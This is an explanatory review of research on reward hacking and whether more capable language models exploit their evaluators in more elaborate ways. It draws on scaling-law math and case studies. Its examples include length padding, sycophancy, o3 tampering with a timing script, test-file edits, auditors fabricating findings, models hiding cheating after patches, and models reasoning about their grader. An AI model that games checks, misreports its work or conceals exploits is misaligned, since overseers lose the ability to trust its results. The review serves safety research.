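# Do more capable AI models find more sophisticated ways to exploit their evaluators?

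## What the question asks and how sophistication could be measured

An AI system is reward hacking, or specification gaming in older usage, when it scores well on a measure without doing the job the measure stands in for. The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of around 60 cases, including a boat in a racing game that circled and hit the same bonus blocks instead of finishing the course. Developers now train language models in a similar way, using scores from people, other models or test programs, and these models hack their rewards too. Researchers disagree about whether the hacks will grow more elaborate as models improve or whether training will keep settling on crude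 ones.

### How a policy learns from an evaluator

The policy is the model in training, which produces answers or actions. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score. Suppose a user asks for a short Python function that sorts dates written as day/month/year, with an explanation. A careless answer sorts the dates as plain text, which puts 02/01/2026 ahead of 15/12/2025.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers. Human judgments are expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards answers with high predicted scores. If the raters rarely run the code and tend to pick the longer, more confident explanation, the reward model will score such explanations highly whether or not the code puts the dates in order. Developers often add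 a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy.

Best-of-n uses the same reward model without training the policy further. The policy writes n answers, say sixteen versions of the date function, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Any flaw in the reward model can therefore affect which version the user gets.

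For code and mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with a test. A program runs the date function on ten lists and checks the results, so a persuasive explanation earns no credit. But a function that recognises those ten lists and returns stored answers also passes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes all these failures to compression, meaning that each evaluator reduces an aim with many parts to one score, so good and bad behaviour can get the same score.

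The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up. The gold reward is a better measure, used to check whether the answers really improved. For the date function, it might come from an expert who tests the function on new lists. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimization begins when the gold score starts to fall. An exploit, or reward hack, is any behaviour that gets a high score from the evaluator without doing what its designers wanted to reward.

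### Cheap tricks, or exploits that grow with the policy

Training can be seen as blind selection, because it reinforces whatever scored well, with no model of the evaluator and no plan to exploit it. An exploit has to turn up in the policy's own samples before training can reinforce it, and it has to raise the score often enough to stand out from chance. Length, flattery, a confident tone and neat formatting meet both conditions, because they are common in ordinary text and help an answer about divorce law as much as one about sorting dates. A falsehood that relies on one rater's ignorance of one topic rarely turns up and raises the score only once. On this view, training will keep finding exploits that need little skill and work across many prompts.

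The classic evidence for this picture is old and comes from much weaker models than today's. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies of 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On a set of web questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained once length was equal. The remainder was 27% on a set of dialogues and 53% on technical questions, so length explained less of the gain there. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for closeness to a target length. On the web questions, this policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour long answers.

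The reward model amplified the raters' slight preference for longer answers. On the web questions, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72.

The evidence on sycophancy, the habit of seeking approval by agreeing with the user, is more mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants of the time by questioning their answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer won, though truthfulness also helped. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with the reward model for Claude 2 reduced the tendency to repeat a user's mistakes, but reinforcement learning increased it.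 In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every model with later training. That later training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training, so the finding does not show that training for approval alone causes the habit.

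In the best-known early case, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people judged a simulated robot by comparing pairs of short video clips. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth. The trick was crude, but it depended on where that particular camera stood. Trial and error, with no understanding of the evaluator, can find a weakness specific to that evaluator if the weakness is large and present in every trial.

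The rival view is that these findings describe weak policies, and that stronger ones will find exploits tailored to the particular evaluator and case. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. Gao and colleagues similarly warned that the trends in their own curves might break down once models could actively manipulate the reward model, which they thought their models were too weak to do.

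By 2025 there were examples to support the argument. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* holds that earlier systems found their hacks by accident, while recent ones often exploit evaluators deliberately, reasoning about how they are scored and choosing actions on that basis. The essay explains this partly by capability, since many of the newer hacks were too difficult for any model from before 2024, even one inclined to try them. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same case with later examples, including a model that worked out which benchmark it was being tested on and then decoded the answer key.

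Wang and colleagues arrange exploits in levels that policies move through as they grow more capable. The levels are, in order, exploiting surface features such as length, producing reasoning that only looks sound, exploiting a judge's biases, and tampering with the tests and tools. But these levels are also typical of different settings. Padding is typical of chat models trained on preferences, while test-tampering is typical of coding agents that can edit files. A chat model with no access to the test file cannot rewrite it, however capable it is, so moving up the levels could reflect new opportunities as much as new ability.

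Strong models still learn some very simple tricks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which belonged to one of the most capable model families of its day. The company traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The word then spread to answers outside that personality.

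### Rate, sophistication and harm

Much of the literature conflates three quantities that can vary independently. The exploit rate is the share of attempts that contain any exploit. Sophistication is how demanding the exploit is for the policy. Harm is how much worse the outcome is when the exploit succeeds.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows that the hack rate can change without a change in sophistication. Its experiments planted the same kinds of loophole in simple puzzles, then made the puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with each step in difficulty. The models and loopholes stayed the same, but honest play became less rewarding. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate, or inferring an effect of model size from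 comparisons between models. Rogero also separates rate from sophistication, reporting more sophisticated hacks from more capable models but mixed results on whether such models hack more often.

The harm an exploit does doesn't track its sophistication either. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to control cars joining a motorway and rewarded average speed, although the real aim was a short average journey. Small networks merged the cars, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road so that the traffic already on the motorway never had to slow down. Stopping a car is simple, but it defeated the real aim because the stopped cars went nowhere. The goblins, by comparison, did users very little harm.

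Four measures of sophistication are useful. The table applies them to the padding that Singhal and colleagues found and to a hack by OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3 could read the test script, which ran a reference solution and then o3's program, compared the outputs and timed the result.

| Measure | Padding an answer | o3's timing hack |
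|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | One: keep writing | Several: copy the reference solution's output while the script runs, repair a bug in the copying code, then tamper with the clock |
| Knowledge of the evaluator | None | How the script checks outputs and measures time |
| Fit to the case | Works on almost any prompt | Works only where the submitted code can reach the reference output or the clock |
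| Detectability by a fixed evaluator | A word count reveals the length, but the reward model pays for it | A timing script can miss it; a person reading the code sees it at once |

The two exploits fall in the expected order in the first three rows but not in the last, because o3 had labelled its method a "cheating route" in a code comment, so an exploit can take many steps and still be obvious to anyone who looks.

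*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) separates explicit hacking, which is visible in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, from implicit hacking, where the written reasoning looks plausible and hides the exploit. A very simple exploit may need no written reasoning, in which case a monitor that reads only the reasoning can't detect it.

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) permitted AI research agents to game their tasks and had a panel of language models rate each successful method from 1 to 10 for efficacy, generality, craft and novelty. They measured separately whether a reviewer noticed the exploit. The direct methods that scored highest were often easy to detect, and less direct ones got past review more often. The choice of measure matters a great deal, because their scale rates a method higher if it carries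 over to new data, whereas in the argument about low-effort tricks, working everywhere is a sign of low effort.

Detectability can be used to compare policies only if the evaluator stays the same. If a newer model's raters have better tools than an older model's raters had, the newer model's exploits will look cruder than they are. Two kinds of experiment keep the judge's situation the same and test persuasion directly. In consultancy, one adviser argues to a judge for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers.

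### Three meanings of "more capable"

A policy can have more parameters, receive more training, or do more reasoning before it answers. Each of these could affect its exploits differently.

More parameters let a policy represent more complicated behaviour, but they do not by themselves add pressure to exploit anything. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, though two sizes are thin evidence. Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of a hundred or more and found that larger networks did worse on the real objective in some tasks, sometimes abruptly at a particular size, as with the stopped cars. In other tasks in the same study, larger networks did not do worse. The results may differ because the task with the cars had an exploit that small networks missed, while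 both language models could find the reward model's faults.

More training against an evaluator makes the policy better at the task, but it also gives selection more chances to find and reinforce an exploit. In an Atari game that Pan and colleagues used, the proxy and the true reward rose together early on, and then further training lowered the true reward. Longer training against the evaluator could just as well entrench a crude exploit as uncover a subtle one. More training on other material, such as a larger library of code, might expand what the policy can do without optimizing it further against this evaluator.

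A model that can reason at run time and read the test file can construct an exploit that training never reinforced. Huang and colleagues examined 57 runs in which agents hacked a task without being told to, and could identify where the hacking began in 51. The median starting point was 71% of the way through the run. In about half of those 51 runs, the trigger was something the agent had come across while working, such as exposed test labels.

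Released models seldom differ in only one of these respects. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports higher exploit rates in models such as o3, which had extensive reinforcement learning and reason at length, than in models such as GPT-4o. The two groups differ in both training and reasoning, so the comparison cannot show which raises the rate. An experiment to isolate the effect of run-time reasoning would have to keep one model's weights fixed and vary only how long it may think.

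## What selection on reward can find, and how that depends on the policy

Before reward training, a language model assigns some probability to almost every answer, honest or not. A short calculation shows how far reinforcement learning can shift that probability towards high-scoring answers, and why the same evaluator can push weak and strong policies towards different exploits.

### Reweighting the starting policy

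Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy gives answer y to some prompt, and r(y) for the evaluator's score. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the second line to get r(y) and put the result into the first, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies match, so π* is the best policy available.

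Selection multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its score, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever its score. A larger t = 1/β means stronger selection. We can also read t as training time. If each answer gains probability in proportion to its current probability and how far it scores above the average, the policy passes through exactly these reweightings as t increases.

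Best-of-n has a similar limit. Picking the highest-reward answer from n samples makes any one answer at most n times as likely. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n (natural log), and equals this when no two answers tie. The bound is about 1.8 for 16 samples and only about 10.5 for 100,000.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much real improvement is possible at a given KL. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that has moved by a KL of K from its starting point can raise the average gold reward by at most σ√(2K), which is 1.9σ for best-of-16 and 4.6σ for best-of-100,000. The number of human comparisons used to train the reward model sets a second ceiling, which rises only with the square root of the logarithm of that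 number. Past that ceiling, extra optimization cannot produce real improvement and risks overoptimization. The bell curve suits ordinary variation in quality, but a proxy reward may not follow one, because a rare exploit can score far above everything else.

The same logic covers habits as well as single answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define a trait as any measurable property of an answer, such as agreeing with the user. They show that when training changes the policy, the average level of the trait changes by

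Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the factor by which the answer's probability grew. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait can spread without earning anything itself, provided it tends to occur in answers that score well. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The trait rose when it went along with quality and fell when it went against it. If no action showed the trait, it could not move at all.

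### A crude exploit and an elaborate one

In the date-sorting example, suppose the evaluator reads the explanation and also runs a test. A crude exploit is to state confidently that the code has passed thorough checks. A more elaborate one is to work out which lists the test uses and return stored answers for them. Suppose, for illustration, that the crude exploit scores 1 point more than an honest answer and the elaborate one scores 2 points more. Suppose also that any policy starts with a 1 in 100 chance of producing the crude exploit, while the chance of producing the elaborate one starts at 1 in a million for a weak policy and 1 in 1,000 for a strong one.

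Reweighting multiplies the odds of the crude exploit against an honest answer by exp(t), so the two are equally likely at t = log(100) = 4.6. It multiplies the odds of the elaborate exploit by exp(2t), so that exploit becomes as likely as an honest answer at t = 6.9 for the weak policy and t = 3.5 for the strong one. The table gives each exploit's share of all answers, and honest answers make up the rest.

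| Selection strength t | Weak policy, crude | Weak policy, elaborate | Strong policy, crude | Strong policy, elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2.3 | 9% | 0.01% | 8% | 8% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 0.5% | 8% | 83% |
| 6.9 | 83% | 8% | 1% | 99% |
| 9.2 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 11.5 | 9% | 91% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

In the weak policy, the crude exploit dominates for a long time. In the strong policy, it never gets above about 14%, because the elaborate exploit overtakes it at t = 2.3, while most answers are still honest. The evaluator and the crude exploit are the same in both cases, and only the starting probability of the elaborate exploit differs.

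With enough selection, though, even the weak policy comes to use the elaborate exploit more often than the crude one. The crude exploit starts out 10,000 times as likely, but the elaborate exploit's extra point of reward multiplies its odds against the crude one by exp(t), which grows without limit. If exact reweighting described real training, capability would affect only how soon elaborate exploits overtook crude ones.

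### What a finite number of samples can reach

Real training scores only the answers it samples. In 100,000 samples, the weak policy is expected to produce the elaborate exploit 0.1 times, so there is roughly a 10% chance of it appearing at all. The strong policy is expected to produce it 100 times. Both will produce the crude exploit about 1,000 times.

If the weak policy never samples the elaborate exploit, nothing raises that exploit's probability directly, and its probability falls as the crude exploit becomes more common. At t = 6.9, the elaborate exploit would make up 8% of answers under exact reweighting. If training reweighted only the honest and crude answers, it would make up about 1 in 11 million, a smaller share than at the start.

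A budget of 100,000 samples is small by current standards. The reinforcement learning run in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) generated over 100 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, in four weeks. At that scale, an exploit with a probability of 1 in a million per rollout should appear about 100 times if it works on every task. But if the rollouts are spread evenly over 100,000 tasks and the exploit works on only one of them, that task gets 1,000 attempts and the expected number of appearances falls to 0.001. Larger runs are therefore much more likely to find a rare exploit that works on many tasks than an equally rare one that works on a single task.

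Partial credit and generalization can both weaken the sampling limit. Suppose an exploit has a probability of 1 in a million because it takes three steps, each with a chance of 1 in 100. If only the complete exploit earns reward, training can't reinforce it until all three steps occur together. If each step earns partial credit, training can make the first step common, then the second, and about 100 samples may be enough to find each one. Generalization can help because a neural network doesn't store its answers separately, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others. A policy that earns reward for a simple edit to a test file in one task may become more likely to try different edits in other tasks, including edits it has never sampled.

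How far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it could already produce is unsettled for ordinary skills too. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on how such models learn, gives some support to the view that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing behaviour. In the first of the two training stages it describes, the model overwhelmingly samples tokens it has already explored, whether or not they are the best ones. The survey also warns of entropy collapse, a loss of variety in the model's output that can make further training useless or harmful.

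However, the same survey also describes a later stage in which reasoning ability emerges, once basic capabilities have built up. Reflection AI likewise reports that capabilities kept improving as it added reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. But sharpening would also produce steady improvement, since raising a solution's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 greatly improves the average score. Distinguishing sharpening from new ability requires giving the starting model thousands of attempts at problems that only the trained model seems able to solve. The same check would work for exploits. If the starting model produced an exploit in any of those attempts, training had only made that exploit more common.

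### Why cheap tricks could last

In the worked example, a strong policy shifts away from the crude exploit, but that result assumes the elaborate exploit scores higher. With many evaluators, it doesn't. A pass/fail test gives every passing answer the same score, so reweighting multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. The crude exploit then stays 10,000 times as common as the elaborate one in the weak policy and 10 times as common in the strong one, however long training continues. Once nearly every answer passes, the scores barely differ, so selection hardly changes the policy.

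Crude exploits are also often more probable at the start of training, whatever the policy's capability, because each extra step in an elaborate exploit is another chance to fail. A stronger policy may be far more likely to come up with an elaborate exploit, but it can still pad an answer. Early training widens the gap, because a behaviour's gain in one update depends on its current frequency multiplied by its advantage over the average score. In the worked example, the crude exploit initially gains about 5,000 times as much per update as the elaborate one in the weak policy, and about five times as much in the strong one. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, which models how the starting policy shapes later training, uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics".

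Soubki and colleagues found that a tiny language model, with half a billion parameters, can learn the very simple trick of following suggestions in its prompt. They trained the model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a suggestion from another person, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight sampled answers per question, for a total of 12,800 answers. When the researchers then tested the models with suggestions that were always wrong, the models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed nearly all of them. Training didn't reward agreement directly, but following a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing among four options.

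### When honest work pays as well

A model that could do the arithmetic reliably would have gained little or nothing by copying the suggestion. This seriously complicates any forecast that exploits will increase with capability, because a stronger policy is better at the task as well as at cheating.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers pass a pass-or-fail test by using an exploit. If a weak policy solves the task honestly another 10% of the time, exploits make up about 9% of its passing answers. Selection discards the failures and keeps that proportion, so after heavy training about 9% of all answers are exploits. For a strong policy that solves the task honestly 90% of the time, exploits end up as about 1% of answers. On a task so hard that only 1 answer in 1,000 is an honest success, they end up as about 91%, which fits the finding that exploits become more common when honest work gets harder.

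So greater capability could lower the exploit rate on today's tasks while the remaining exploits become more elaborate. But developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, which would push the rate back up.

### Why cheap tricks might give way

Developers notice crude exploits and change the evaluator. In the worked example, suppose they add a check that removes the crude exploit's extra point. The weak policy is then left with honest answers, because it will probably never sample the elaborate exploit. But the strong policy samples that exploit 100 times, and at t = 3.5 the exploit becomes as likely as honest answers.

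*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) explains mathematically why patches can have such abrupt effects. If several behaviours earn nearly the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can switch which one is best, and a policy that maximizes reward will jump to it. In the reweighting formula, a difference of 0.1 points multiplies the odds by about 150 when t = 50. Xu proves that adding a bonus for variety in the policy's choices smooths out the jumps but makes behaviour more random. He applies the theory to reported cases in which a model cheated openly under a weak reward, then concealed its cheating after a naive patch. When a penalty depends on detection, concealing the cheating increases the reward, even if concealment made no difference before.

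Patching an evaluator can leave less to exploit, as it did in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Their first two rewards scored one investigation at a time, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and mixed in targets with nothing to hide. The final auditor slightly outscored the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on audit quality, 72.7 to 68.0, and did very well on a measure of avoiding false alarms. Because the auditor was a small model, this result doesn't show what a stronger one would have found to exploit in the pairwise comparison.

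Elaborate exploits can also get higher reward than simple ones. When an evaluator measures speed, profit or persuasiveness, the score has no obvious maximum, and an answer fitted to that evaluator's particular weakness may score higher than any general-purpose trick. Selection pressure therefore doesn't run out the way it does with a pass-or-fail test.

The strongest reason to expect change is that a capable policy can search for an exploit within a single attempt. Suppose it considers 50 ideas for getting past a test, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and can try them out before submitting. Its chance of finding one that works is nearly 5%, roughly 50 times that of a single guess. The reweighting formula still applies to complete attempts, but training now also reinforces the habit of looking for a weakness. That habit can lead to exploits that no earlier sample contained.

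There is some evidence that models think about how they are being evaluated. OpenAI reports that more capable models appear to be more aware of their situation, and that awareness of being in an evaluation has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, wrote in a forum comment that models in coding environments reason about a literal "grader" and search for one. Developers had already trained these models heavily, so the observations don't show whether reward training created the habit or made an existing one more common.

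### Varied training and the habit of seeking reward

If thinking about the grader is a habit that training can reinforce, then the conditions that favour the habit matter more than the starting probability of any particular exploit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, studies such conditions, among other topics. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for identifying and quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to test arguments that so far have been mostly verbal. The practical aim is to find and change what makes a misaligned trait spread, instead of penalizing the trait after it appears.

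The framework also predicts that, with the same total computation, training on more varied environments will favour strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward.

Part of the reason is that spreading training over more environments leaves fewer attempts in each. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 attempts. With 10 environments, each gets 10,000 attempts, so an exploit that works in only one environment and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each attempt there should appear 10 times. With 10,000 environments, each gets 10 attempts, and the expected number falls to 0.01. A general habit with the same probability in every environment should appear 100 times in both cases, and every success can reinforce it everywhere. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI risk group Redwood Research, also argues, without the numbers, that widely applicable patterns of thought may win out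 because training reinforces them in more circumstances.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, works through a toy version. It sorts every attempt into two kinds, those in which the model reasons about getting reward and those in which it relies on skills specific to the environment. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, the average reward is

p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

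and training can raise all three quantities at once. In a single environment, local skill may improve fast enough to remove the advantage of reward-seeking before p has grown. The outcome changes with many environments if reward-seeking carries over from one to the next and local skill does not, because each new environment then adds to the growth of p and does nothing for local skill elsewhere. The post calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the critical diversity. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher this number, and the relation is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Simulations in which the environments differed from one another gave the same general pattern.

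A behaviour that starts out rare, such as thinking about the grader, may therefore become more common if training is varied enough. But the toy model assumes that reward-seeking and local skill develop independently. A commenter on the post objected that reward-seeking might depend on local skill, since knowing what the grader rewards is of little use to a model that can't produce it. Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments without being reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore also favour general honest skills, and padding if most of the evaluators reward length.

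Padding and studying the grader are both general habits, but they differ in how sophisticated the resulting exploits can be. Padding looks much the same in every environment, while studying the grader can produce a different exploit fitted to each test. It can also produce honest work, whenever that is the surest way to a high score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that the bad behaviour of current models, such as writing expected test results directly into code, looks increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluation, though still a somewhat incoherent one.

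Direct measurements of reward-seeking have given different results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the results are compatible if reward-seeking depends on how a model was trained. Neither experiment tested this by varying the range of training environments.

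## Training against learned reward models and judges

Researchers comparing how weak and strong policies exploit an evaluator need both a proxy score and a gold score for every answer. Human raters could supply the gold scores, but a single study may need a million ratings, so most of these experiments use a stronger model instead.

### The proxy and gold design

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran an experiment whose design later studies followed. Their gold evaluator was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had already trained on human comparisons. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

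Because the gold model produced every label, any gap between the proxy and gold scores comes from the proxy's failure to imitate the gold model. The design can't detect faults that the two models share. If the gold model has learned to favour long answers, padding raises both scores and looks like improvement. Gao and colleagues gave this inability to detect errors in the gold labels as the main limitation of their work.

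They found that the gain in gold score, R, depends in a regular way on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. (This β is not the penalty weight from the previous section.) Overoptimization begins where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, this point is d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × d.

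A modest change in β greatly changes how much optimization is safe. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, a KL of 4, which takes about 150 samples. Halving β would move the peak to d = 4, a KL of 16, which takes about 24 million samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models could withstand more optimization.

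### Early comparisons of policy size

Making the policy larger had much less effect. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, although the researchers had thought the larger policy's might peak substantially earlier. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both policies. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

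They suggest that this kind of training may only reweight what the starting policy already does. A larger policy starts out better at imitating the human-written examples, but it doesn't optimize any harder against the reward model.

In the paper's published experiments, larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones, roughly 2,000, before they did much better than chance. A footnote mentions other internal findings at OpenAI that conflicted with this result, which casts doubt on it but has no bearing on the comparison of policy sizes.

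A later study found that larger models overoptimized less. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, examined methods that do without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which runs the reweighting formula backwards. If a reward determines how much an answer's probability should change, then the change in probability implies a reward:

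r(y) = w × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

where w is the weight of the KL penalty. Training adjusts the policy until the rewards it implies agree with people's choices between answers.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three training methods, each with seven different weights on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones typically rose and then fell as a model moved further from its starting point. Under the same penalties, the 1B model moved much further than the others and began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization, and with one of the three methods it showed little or none.

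These methods use a single network as both the policy and the reward model, so a larger network may be better at both predicting human preferences and acting on them. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize, and that alone could explain the result.

In the same study, Rafailov and colleagues looked more directly at simple exploits by measuring, for each model, how well an answer's length predicted its implied reward. Length was a much better predictor in the 1B model than in the two larger ones. At every size, it was also a better predictor when the policy had little room to move away from its starting point. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, relies more on simple features.

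Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was not the only weakness, but the study doesn't identify the others. It shows that the larger models relied less on one crude feature, not that they found subtler ones.

### Four policy sizes and two kinds of judge

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compares policy sizes much more fully. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to write short stories. For their gold evaluator, they trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some of these judges named the better story immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

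For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and a version of DPO trained the policy towards the winner. The researchers sampled stories from the policy every 10 steps for about 460 steps. The gold evaluator compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

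On stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did. But they usually trained worse policies. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher gold rating. Four of the eight settings paired a 4B judge with policies of different sizes:

| Policy size | When the gold rating peaked with the reasoning judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy, peak against peak (95% interval) |
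|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Near the end | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | Near the end | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | Around step 320 | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 8B | Around step 130 | 302 (158 to 573) |

With the answer-only judge, larger policies did better. With the reasoning judge, the 8B policy still had the highest peak of the four, but it reached that peak early and then declined. Faster learning can't fully explain this, because the 8B policy trained with the answer-only judge didn't peak until step 450. However, each setting had only one training run, and the intervals don't account for variation between runs.

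Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's rating from the reasoning judge that was training it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on separate scales, but each change can be converted into an expected win rate for the later version of the policy against the earlier one. That rate is about 72% by the training judge's ratings and about 15% by the gold ratings.

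Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they don't identify a mechanism. Their two kinds of judge also differed in training as well as reasoning. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate the gold verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The researchers suspect that such reasoning may become unreliable on the unusual stories that an optimized policy writes.

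Training the judge for longer could even make the resulting policy worse. In a separate test, a reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step judge was better.

"Better" here means only that the gold evaluator gave higher ratings. That evaluator was a Qwen3 model, like every judge and policy in the study, and it answered without reasoning, like the judges that did better. Another, larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the story from answer-only training 42 times, which is little better than chance.

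A policy with a crude habit could also get a high gold rating. When the 4B policy trained with the 4B answer-only judge was at its peak, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The judge received only two stories at a time, both for the same prompt, so it could not detect the repetition across prompts. The study doesn't establish whether the line earned reward. Anyone who read ten of the stories in a row would have noticed the repetition.

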